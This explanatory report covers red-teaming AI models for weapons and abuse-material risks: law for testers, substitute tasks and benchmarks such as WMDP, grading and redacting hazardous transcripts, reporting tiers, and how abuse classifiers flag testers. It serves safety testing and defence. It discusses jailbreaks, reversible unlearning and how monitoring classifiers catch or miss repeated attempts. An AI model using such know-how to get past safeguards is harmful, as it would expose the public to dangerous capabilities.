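The main worry about a safe harbor is that offenders would pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. This would protect contracted testers but leave independent researchers exposed. She has also met political resistance from people who see any such protection as a favor to large technology companies. After what she called the "Grok debacle", a reference to xAI's chatbot, she repeated her call for a safe harbor in an opinion piece that Newser summarized.

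Other bills in Congress have dealt with neighboring problems:

- The PROACTIV AI Data Act, announced in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), would encourage developers to remove known abuse images from training data. It would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, as the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports, but it concerns what goes into a model and not what testers get out of it.
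- The ENFORCE Act would apply the same penalties to AI-generated abuse images as to other abuse images. It passed the Senate in December 2025, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025). Without an exception for testers, it would raise the stakes for them too.
- BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill to protect approved cloud companies that store such material for law enforcement. It passed its first chamber in May 2026.

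Senator Mark Warner's *SAFE AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers models that generate realistic images or video, comes closest to addressing testing. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require NIST to produce benchmarks and tests quickly and would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates the forbidden material. The bill has only been introduced. Anyone running those tests would need either legal permission to produce the images or a method that avoids producing them.

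### Nuclear data, export controls and terrorist material

US law can treat information about nuclear weapons as secret even if nobody took it from the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government hasn't declassified. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call "born secret", someone who works out such data from public sources may have produced classified information, and on that reading a language model could too. In 1979 the government briefly stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never fully tested the doctrine.

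The Act's criminal provisions mostly concern people who share or acquire such data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who share it with reason to believe it will be used that way. A good-faith tester is unlikely to meet that standard, but may still be unable to finish the job. Someone has to judge whether the model's answer is correct, and the people who know hold security clearances and may not tell anyone without one. Even confirming a correct answer would disclose something. Testers can be told only if they have a clearance and a need to know, and the government grants both.

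Export controls are a problem mainly when the team includes foreign nationals. Under US rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the same US office. Permanent residents and refugees generally don't count as foreign nationals. The controls cover military technology and some technology for producing dangerous chemicals and pathogens, but not information that is already public, which includes much of what a language model repeats. A model might still assemble or work out something that nobody has published, and a tester who posts it in a shared folder could then export it to every foreign colleague with access. A developer can't waive the rule, but it can apply for a license or restrict who reads the answers.

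US law is more lenient toward testers on weapons instruction. It is a federal crime to teach someone how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, if you intend it to be used in a violent federal crime or know that the recipient plans to use it that way. A tester who sends an answer to the developer's safety team has no such intent. Federal law also forbids possessing biological agents for use as weapons, but this applies to the physical material, not to written answers.

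In Britain the risk starts earlier, because the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist and, since 2019, to view it online. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a terrorist purpose. The Act allows a defense of "reasonable excuse", which expressly includes journalism and academic research. A commercial tester is not a journalist and usually not an academic, but the list of excuses is open-ended. A clear contract and a record of what the tester was asked to do would be good evidence, but a court would have to weigh it, and the developer can't guarantee the outcome.

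### How governments test what private testers may not

A government can use staff with the necessary clearances and run the model on a secure system so that its answers don't leak. The staff compare the answers with information that the developer isn't allowed to see. They give the developer conclusions it can lawfully receive, such as whether the model's answers raised concern and which kinds of question should have stronger safeguards. The developer gets less detail than it would from a private tester, and the public usually gets even less.

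Some US politicians want to make this kind of testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal under which the Department of Energy would red-team advanced models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Those that refused, or released a model without complying, would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. President Trump chose voluntary testing for cyberattacks. His June 2026 order asks leading developers to submit their most capable models before public release and gives agencies up to 30 days to test them, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

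Anthropic began working on nuclear weapons risks in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA staff questioned Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic then wanted a classifier that could detect dangerous nuclear conversations among its ordinary users. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how the two organizations built one even though neither could show the other its best evidence.

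The NNSA knew what a worrying conversation would look like, but much of the reason was classified, and Anthropic had promised to keep its users' conversations private. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with people without clearance, designed to separate weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into instructions for a language model that classifies conversations.

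The partners tested the classifier on several hundred synthetic prompts, which came from no real user and contained no secrets. They could check its decisions against the correct labels and revise the instructions to correct mistakes. In this preliminary test, the classifier labeled about 96% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and raised no false alarms.

Those figures are encouraging, but the test prompts were probably clearer than real conversations, because people who know the warning signs wrote both the prompts and the instructions. About one harmful prompt in twenty still got through, and a determined user can try more than once. On real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms over conversations about events in the Middle East, and Anthropic used a second stage of review to sort them out. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers,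 who didn't know it was running.

The method works because recognizing a suspicious request takes less secret knowledge than checking the answer. It can show whether a safeguard catches people seeking help with a weapon, but cleared testers still have to determine whether the model could actually help them.

### How substitute tasks work

Testers without legal permission to test a dangerous task can often use a substitute, which is a safer task chosen because success on it indicates ability on the dangerous one. Testers also use substitutes where the law would permit the real task, because a real protocol or pathogen would be dangerous to have around. As a substitute, they can use a harmless organism or chemical that takes similar skills to handle, ask questions that stop short of the dangerous knowledge, or test the parts of a dangerous task separately.

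In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced laboratory tests that used standard biological tasks, such as growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. None of these tasks produces a weapon, and students do many of them. The idea was that someone who needs AI help with them would also need it for more dangerous work.

If a novice succeeds at a harmless substitute task with a model's help, testers can conclude that the model would also help with the dangerous task, but only if the same difficulties decide success in both. If the substitute is easier than the real task, failure is good evidence that the person would fail at the real one, but success is weak evidence that they would succeed. If the substitute is harder, success is the good evidence and failure the weak. Testers should therefore say whether they think the substitute is easier or harder, and ideally ask someone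 with experience of both tasks.

The inference can fail in several ways:

- The substitute may leave out the hardest step, such as getting hold of materials or producing enough of something for it to be a threat.
- The model may have seen far more about the harmless task in its training data, so its help looks better than it would be on the dangerous one.
- Safeguards may block the dangerous request and let the harmless one through, in which case the test overstates the danger from ordinary users.
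- Real attackers may have more time, money or training than the people in the test, in which case the test understates the danger.

### Questions near the dangerous knowledge: WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set of substitute questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The set contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of what an attacker would need. They then removed sensitive and export-controlled material so that anyone could use the set.

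WMDP was also meant to measure "unlearning", which means altering a model to remove dangerous knowledge but keep the rest. The paper's proposed method lowered one small model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while mostly preserving its general abilities.

Later work showed why neither a high nor a low score is strong evidence of what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that models could answer some of the biology questions through shortcuts in how the options were written, without the knowledge the questions were supposed to test. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that a little more training on a few unrelated examples restored most of the supposedly unlearned abilities, which means the model had kept knowledge that the benchmark didn't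 detect.

Multiple-choice questions are also a weak substitute because recognizing a correct answer is much easier than solving a problem in the laboratory. WMDP was a sensible first attempt and made it easy to compare models in 2024. It is now mostly of historical interest, since a strong model's high score is little evidence that it would help a novice do anything.

### Testing the parts separately

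Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has proposed a component test for image models. If a model can produce images of children and also images of nude adults, Thorn assumes the model can combine the two. Testers can check each part lawfully and never have to produce the combination. The test is reasonable as a warning, but it can't show whether the developer's safeguards would block the combination, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

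It is also risky to assume that a model is safe because it lacks one of the parts. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment with harmless images. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce a combined image, in this case a child wearing glasses. The result was preliminary, and the model may have learned the concept from the remaining 6%. But a developer that filters a large data set will probably miss some images too.

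Working with an authorized organization avoids some of these inferences, but it is slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, says that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review abuse material. He adds that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

### A laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins

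The most direct evidence on how AI help affects novices' laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They then attempted a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. The study was preregistered, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

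The study used ordinary laboratory tasks to model the steps by which scientists produce a virus from its genetic material, so nobody had to make a dangerous one. The main question was how many people would complete the core sequence. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers also fitted a model to all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. People with AI also seemed to get further through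 tasks they didn't finish.

This does not prove that the models gave no help. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could detect only a very large effect on completion. Small gains can also compound. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. The completion figures show no sign of such an increase, but too few people finished to rule it out.

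The result is still evidence against the view that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into capable virologists. Most participants failed even though the trial gave them a laboratory and they didn't have to hide or obtain anything illegal. I think the real task is probably at least as hard as the harmless version, and if so, most novices would have failed at that too. Success on the harmless version would have been less informative, because novices might still have failed at the real task.

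The trial provides much less evidence about people with laboratory training, who may need help with only one or two difficult steps. It didn't test whether participants could obtain dangerous materials, produce a virus in quantity or spread it. A small share of novices finished, and a malicious group would need only one member who could. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may explain the work better or spot more of a beginner's mistakes.

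Written tests can give different results from hands-on ones. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that people who wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Those participants only wrote about a dangerous task, whereas Hong's did real work with harmless materials. The models and the scoring also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer with only the written test would know that its model improves plans, but would have to guess how many of them would work in a laboratory.

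## Grading, storing and redacting hazardous outputs

Substitute tasks reduce the dangerous text a test produces but don't eliminate it. Once a model has given a tester a dangerous answer, somebody has to decide how bad it is, who may read it and whether to keep it.

Much of what red teamers collect, such as offensive text, can hurt the people who read it but isn't hazardous, because it couldn't help anyone cause serious harm outside the test. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's early models behave badly, and most of the common topics were offensive ones such as discrimination, hate speech and bullying. Reviewers could preview each transcript and skip it. This is a good way to protect them from upsetting material, but an expert who has to judge a model's answer about weapons can't skip it.

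Other outputs are alarming but wrong. Some of the crowdworkers tried to extract personal information, and the models sometimes responded with addresses that didn't exist. Weapons instructions may likewise frighten a layperson when a specialist can see they would fail. Such an answer is less dangerous than a correct one, but not necessarily safe, because a reader with some training might spot the mistake and fix it.

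An answer may also be correct but so easy to find elsewhere that the model has added almost nothing. This is usually true of a paragraph from a standard textbook. However, public information can still become more dangerous when someone draws attention to it.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This philosophy paper names several types. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable reader may work them out, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps them do so.

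An attention hazard comes from pointing people toward an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already known. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for the effective ones, so a defender who publicly ranks the worst threats does part of that search for them. In red teaming, a report can create an attention hazard by naming the topic on which a model was most helpful, even if it quotes none of the model's output.

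After a drug-discovery company in North Carolina accepted an invitation to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons, two of its scientists quickly thought of using their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They reversed the scoring so that the software rewarded predicted toxicity. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, according to the review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. In 2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, reported that the software predicted many of the molecules would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

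The researchers published the result as a warning but withheld the operational detail, which in Bostrom's terms means they released the idea without the data. They had thought of the idea quickly, so a malicious chemist might have too, and people who could reduce the risk needed to know about it. But every reader of the paper also learned that the method works, at least on a computer.

Bostrom warns that secrecy can backfire as well, because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. If a developer normally publishes its biology results but omits them for one model, attentive readers will guess why. Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his categories can help a grader notice a risk but aren't enough to decide whether to publish.

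### Five grading criteria

Before testing began, the experts in Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity project decided how accurate the model's answers had to be, and how often it had to give them, for them to count as dangerous (*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, 2023). A grader needs to make similar judgments about a single answer, and five criteria cover most of them.

- **Accuracy** is whether the advice would work. Only someone who knows the subject can judge this. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that crowdworkers who asked for instructions on making bombs or illegal drugs could tell whether the answers were any good.
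- **Specificity** is how much the answer leaves the reader to work out. A general description of a technique is less useful than exact instructions for carrying it out.
- **Completeness** is how much of the whole task the answer covers. An answer can be very specific about one step and omit the rest.
- **Availability elsewhere** is how easily the same person could get the same help without the model.
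- **Severity** is how much harm would follow if someone succeeded.

Availability is the easiest to misjudge, because a grader may check only whether the facts are online. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on restricting what language models can reveal, the main risk is that a model can explain existing information step by step to people who otherwise lack the education to use it. This is plausible, but a clearer explanation doesn't guarantee practical success. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI help were no more likely to complete the core sequence than those with only the internet. A grader should therefore ask what a particular kind of person could have done with a search engine and a reasonable amount of time.

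Averaging the five grades would be a mistake. If each runs from 0 to 4, an answer with an error that makes it useless could score 0 on accuracy but 4 on the other criteria, because it is specific, complete, unavailable elsewhere and about a very severe threat. Its average would be an alarming 3.2. Conversely, an answer that supplies one missing step would score badly on completeness, yet it might be all that a skilled attacker needs. Separate grades with a sentence of explanation are more useful, especially if the grader adds whom the answer would help.

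Graders will still disagree. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate the success of each attack in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. The researchers had deliberately not defined "harmful", so a written definition might have helped, and specialists grading answers in their own field might agree more. A second independent grader is still worth having for a serious finding, although it means one more person reads the answer.

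A language model can do some of the grading. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes a study in which one model attacked others and a separate model judged the results. Fewer people then have to read hazardous text, but someone still has to check the judge, and the researchers warn that these reviewers face much the same exposure as people who red team by hand. If the judge runs on another company's servers, that company receives a copy of everything the judge grades.

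### Why jailbreaks and fragments need their own grades

A working jailbreak can be hazardous even if it contains no dangerous science, because it gives access to information that the model's safeguards would otherwise block. A universal jailbreak does this even for questions the tester never asked. A leaked jailbreak can therefore help with many more problems than a leaked answer, and anyone who can copy and paste can use it. It remains dangerous until the developer blocks it, and it may also work on other companies' models. A tester who redacts the model's answer but not the prompt may leave the more dangerous part of the transcript in place.

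A red-team archive needs its own grade, which may be higher than the grade of anything in it. Causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, as Anthropic noted, so a single piece may deserve a low grade. But the experts who built the archive chose the questions, threw out the wrong answers and sorted the rest by subject, which is much of the work that someone starting from public sources would have to do.

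In the 1960s, the US government tested how much someone could work out from public fragments of information. In the Nth Country Experiment, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from open sources alone. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified documents, show that they began in spring 1964 and had a credible design about three years later. Although their sources were all public, the design was secret under the "born secret" doctrine as soon as they wrote it down.

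The Energy Department still withholds even the list of public works that the physicists consulted. The list is a clear example of an attention hazard because it points to the useful sources and leaves out the useless ones. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have built the weapon, because the laboratory chose very able physicists and excluded the problems of obtaining nuclear material and manufacturing the device.

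### One transcript from capture to deletion

Suppose a contracted biologist is questioning an unreleased model, and it gives an answer that seems to solve a difficult step in making something dangerous. The biologist stops and makes the kind of record that OpenAI asks of its testers, adding the model's version and settings. Doing this inside the developer's testing platform is safest, because a screenshot or a pasted note creates another copy that someone has to track. In its account of its secure interface, Anthropic doesn't explain how it captured or stored what the experts found.

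The biologist then gives the answer a provisional grade, and a specialist at the developer checks it. The industry's main guidance on reporting biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), suggests general labels such as "medium", "high" and "critical" for the results of a whole evaluation, but has no shared scale for grading an individual transcript. Testers working for different developers could therefore give the same answer different grades.

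Graders also have to be careful about what they write. If an expert explains why an answer would fail, the explanation supplies the correction and may be more dangerous than the answer itself. The Livermore laboratory worried about similar leaks. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that the laboratory kept the physicists apart from other staff and made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would give them a hint.

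Next, the transcript needs restricted storage. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of voluntary practices, suggests a secure environment with suitably cleared officials for evaluations involving national security. It also calls for "robust security measures" to protect sensitive information that developers give to governments. Anthropic similarly asks for strong information security. These principles are sound, but the people running each project still have to decide whether to encrypt the transcript, which server to keep it on and whether to include it in ordinary backups. The Forum's guidance covers who may learn of a finding but has no rules for storing one.

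The Nth Country Experiment is the most detailed public example of controlling access by name. The laboratory numbered 109 copies of Dobson and colleagues' report and kept a list of who received them. The copy that went to a congressional committee had a sheet for anyone who read any part of it to initial and date. A digital archive can do the same with individual logins and a record of who opened each file. Both systems shorten the list of suspects after a leak, though neither can stop an authorized reader from photographing a page.

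If the biologist worked on the developer's platform, the developer already has the transcript, and the report only needs to give its reference number. A testing firm that ran the model through its own software has to send the transcript, and ordinary email would leave copies in two mail systems. NIST's template already calls for terms on transmission, and an AI tester's rules of engagement could name one recipient and one encrypted channel. In 2023 Anthropic was piloting a process for developers and others to report risks and mitigations to one another, but its announcement doesn't describe how they would exchange a hazardous transcript.

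Different readers need different versions. Engineers who repair the safeguards need the full prompt and usually the answer. A manager deciding whether to release the model needs the grade, the reasons for it and an idea of how often the problem occurs. The UK government recommends giving authorities the full information and omitting from public reports anything that exposes a model's vulnerabilities or helps dangerous capabilities spread, unless publishing it would do enough to reduce the risk.

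Redaction can fail because an expert who sees every step of a procedure except one may be able to infer the missing step. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, similarly found that leaving sensitive data out of the training set didn't stop machine learning models in chemistry from extrapolating into the gap, while deliberately adding errors to the data made their predictions worse. Red teamers shouldn't add errors to a transcript, since a transcript with false details is no longer evidence. It is better to remove more of the surrounding text and describe in general terms what the missing passage did.

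### Using the transcript to train safeguards

Ganguli and colleagues published one of the clearest accounts of how red-team transcripts become safeguards. At each turn of a conversation, the crowdworker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those choices to train a "preference model", which scores answers for harmlessness. In one system, the chatbot wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that scored best. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot itself to write answers that scored well. With this second method, larger models were harder to attack.

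After its biosecurity project, Anthropic used similar approaches, adding training changes and classifiers to its public model. It reports that the training changes meaningfully reduced harmful outputs and that the classifiers made it harder to collect the chain of expert answers needed to do harm.

The preference model learned from the harmful answers, so heavily redacted transcripts would have been of little use for training it. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the same data could help someone build a harmful model. Someone could reverse a harmlessness score to reward the most harmful answers, much as Urbina's group did with toxicity.

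Training also creates more copies. Our biologist's transcript may eventually be in the original archive, a training set, a collection of test questions and the backups of all three. The developer can't reliably keep a later promise to delete it unless someone has kept a list of where the copies went.

### Deletion and later checking

NIST's template requires the parties to agree on how they will destroy sensitive findings. The Frontier Model Forum sets no retention period or deletion date. Individual contracts may set these, but OpenAI's published terms treat the agreement as confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell when a transcript is due for deletion. An expiry date for confidentiality, such as the two years in one of OpenAI's excerpts, doesn't replace a deletion date, because a working protocol for a weapon is still as dangerous after two years.

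Deleting a transcript early keeps it from being stolen, but then nobody can check it later. If an outside expert doubts the grade, or a developer claims that it never saw a warning, the transcript would be the best evidence. Grades can also go out of date, and a later review of old cyber transcripts may reveal behavior that everyone missed at the time.

Deleting only the answer and saving the prompt and model settings would let the developer rerun the test. However, the model may answer differently the second time, the developer has to keep the old model, and the saved prompt may itself be a jailbreak.

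A better compromise is to keep one encrypted copy, with a named person responsible for it and a date for reviewing whether to keep it, and delete the others. The tester can keep a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. In a dispute, the tester can recompute the hash from the developer's copy to check whether anyone has altered it, but can't practically reconstruct a long answer from the hash. Someone qualified would still have to read the text to judge whether the grade was right.

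### What testers may keep

The contract determines what testers may keep. A promise of confidentiality alone doesn't protect the data, because a tester who tells nobody can still lose an unencrypted laptop. According to NIST's guide, a strict contract may cut off access to all assessment data after the final report.

If the agreement doesn't cover storage, a prudent tester keeps no hazardous text on a personal machine and asks the developer for written instructions. Ordinary devices make copies that their owners forget about. Phones back up photographs, folders sync to cloud storage, and meeting software may transcribe a call in which two experts discuss an answer. If the law forbids possessing the material, the tester must not keep it, even if the contract allows it.

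Notes need the same care as transcripts, since a good paraphrase of a dangerous answer is also dangerous. A tester's own notes can record the reference number, the time, the grade and a sentence such as "the model supplied the missing step", without the step itself. Such notes are enough to write most reports, but not to defend the tester if the developer disputes the finding or accuses the tester of going out of scope. A tester who gives up all copies should therefore ask for a right to inspect the developer's copy. A contract can't make experts forget what they have read, which is another reason to limit how many of them see the worst answers.

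Academic teams may keep more because they often run the models themselves. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tested only models that the researchers had permission to attack. The published paper shortens an example about making a toxin, and the researchers didn't release the full set of attacks and answers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three reporting tiers

On 18 March 2025, after discussions with experts, the Frontier Model Forum published reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, which include red teaming. The tiers sort information about these evaluations by how widely an evaluator should share it. An asterisk marks items that may belong in a different tier if the results are worrying.

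| Tier | Who receives the information | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public disclosure | anyone | research question; scientific domain; general methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings in general terms\*; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | for example, government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | complete threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; techniques used to enhance the model\* |
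| 3. Private disclosure | those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard. For example, a public report should include a sample question from a benchmark but may have to remove the virus's name from it. Threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed, belong in Tier 2, though the Forum would keep the most catastrophic ones mostly private.

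The biologist's transcript isn't explicitly on the list, but it belongs in Tier 3 as a specific vulnerability if it contains a method for getting a particular model to give dangerous answers. The developer could tell a trusted network that some model has such a weakness, as long as it didn't identify the model or the method. The public might learn only the overall risk level.

A vulnerability can leave Tier 3 once the developer has fixed it or after a set time (the Frontier Model Forum's example is 12 months). Software companies are used to such deadlines, which pressure them to fix flaws. But Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and sharing one after a year could spread a jailbreak that still works. SecureBio's Astra report is an easier case because it disclosed both the poor refusal rate of an early variant and that OpenAI had supplied a better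 variant.

The guidance is also unclear about whether to name a vulnerable model that is publicly available. In one passage, the Frontier Model Forum favors naming the model so that outside security experts can help, even if this increases the information hazard. In another, it advises against publishing which model was tested if the results reveal a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risks. Evaluators could reconcile the two by naming the model and withholding the weakness, but readers may then look for it. The Forum's members are AI developers, which also have a commercial reason to prefer silence about their own models.

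Experts disagreed about whether to publish techniques for enhancing a model before a test, such as giving it tools or extra training. Many were in favor, because an outsider can't interpret a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried. The Forum put these techniques in Tier 2 because there was no consensus, but suggested that a public report could give the number of hours spent. Some experts argued for more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, since a mistaken claim of safety could lead to a dangerous release, and details of a test that a model truly failed are less useful to an attacker.

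The tiers don't appear to have changed since. At the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no revised version, though it listed a report on third-party assessments from August 2025 and a brief on information sharing and incident reporting from May 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), from another group, is a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations when they describe a new model.

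### Redaction and replication

Other researchers can't repeat a test without its prompts, its methods for getting the most out of the model and its scoring. An attacker would want the same things, so a well-redacted report is usually hard to replicate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty about chemical and biological risks from AI to such limits. Running or publishing certain studies may be illegal, and governments classify much of the relevant data.

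Anthropic had already chosen to publish little in 2023. It reported that its models sometimes produced accurate, detailed biological knowledge at an expert level, that larger models were more capable, and that serious risks might arrive within two or three years. It called the detailed findings "highly sensitive" and shared them only with selected audiences, including government and other developers. It didn't name the areas of biology in which the model did best. This avoided an attention hazard, but the public couldn't check how Anthropic had arrived at its worrying forecast.

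A year earlier, the company had been much more open. Ganguli and colleagues released all 38,961 of its crowdworkers' attacks, after using an automatic filter to remove what looked like personal information. They thought the data would help others build classifiers and study attacks, and few groups could afford to collect it, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. But the data could also help someone train a harmful model, expose weaknesses in existing systems, upset readers or embarrass the company. They consulted academics and people from three other companies before deciding, but said they would have preferred a neutral forum.

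Both decisions were reasonable because the material was so different. The crowdworkers mostly obtained offensive text from models that are weak by today's standards, whereas the biosecurity experts knew what to ask for and could recognize a correct answer. It is therefore better to base publication decisions on how hazardous the findings are than on a general policy of openness or secrecy.

The Nth Country Experiment shows how heavy redaction can keep outsiders from evaluating work even decades later. Two Livermore experts wrote a critique of the physicists' design, and the unredacted parts suggest they disagreed with some of the calculations. According to the Nuclear Museum, so much of the document is missing that their objections are unclear. Nearly sixty years later, the public knows that the laboratory considered the experiment a success but can't judge how good the design was.

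Some of the redaction was probably unnecessary. The National Security Archive found that reviewers had apparently removed a basic design choice from one report after releasing it in another, and the Archive has appealed. Red-team reports would benefit from a similar check. If whoever redacts a passage records the reason, a second reviewer can restore anything harmless or already public.

The most practical way to replicate a dangerous result is to have a second qualified team repeat the test in private and publish only whether it got the same result. This gives the public some evidence beyond the first team's word, but it also means more people learn the method. If the developer chooses the second team, readers also have to trust that choice.

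## Tester accounts, abuse enforcement and safe harbors

Abuse enforcement is the set of warnings, blocks, suspensions and referrals that a developer applies to accounts that appear to break its usage policy. It targets the same behavior that the developer hires testers to produce. A tester who loses an account mid-project can't confirm what the model did and may lose access to the conversations that prove it.

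### Why testing looks like abuse

Enforcement usually begins with classifiers. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a two-stage system in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model checks them against a list of dangerous kinds of content.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can block the answer or send the request to another model. A tester who doesn't notice the switch will evaluate the wrong model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed dual-use work such as virology and toxicology to a different model, Opus 5, and that a safety margin also caught some low-risk questions.

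Flags can also count against the account. One flag is weak evidence of misuse because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Someone with 200 conversations a year then has about an 18% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. Repeated flags are therefore much more suspicious than a single one, but a red teamer may collect three in a morning. The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they won't be for a virologist whose harmless questions keep using the same alarming words.

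After an account is flagged, a person may review it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) cites OpenAI's description of its process for GPT-4, in which reviewers and automated systems identify misuse, and violations lead to warnings, suspensions and bans. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may also notify law enforcement in egregious cases of biological misuse. Developers rarely publish how many flags it takes to lose an account. This is reasonable, because an attacker could stay just under a published limit, but it also prevents testers from planning around the limit.

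Red-team traffic has most of the signs of abuse that a reviewer would look for. Testers return to one forbidden subject, reword requests that the model refused, and build on whatever works. A firm whose staff send similar prompts from many accounts may appear to be running a distillation attack. Such attacks extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The main difference between testing and abuse is intent, which a classifier can't reliably infer from text. Anthropic's own red teamers, for example, set off its nuclear classifier.

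### Four ways of sparing testers

Developers can exempt a tester's account from abuse enforcement, move the test away from the public product, supply a model with fewer safeguards, or admit the tester to a program for verified professionals, and each option changes what the test measures.

| Method | What the tester can measure | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-listed account | whether the model and any classifiers left on block an attack, over a long campaign | whether the developer would have closed the account |
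| Separate test environment | unreleased models and safeguards | how the live product, with its account checks and reviewers, would respond |
| Model with reduced safeguards | what the model is able to do | how hard it would be for a member of the public to get the same help |
| Verified-access program | what a vetted customer could do, including a dishonest one | what an unverified user could do |

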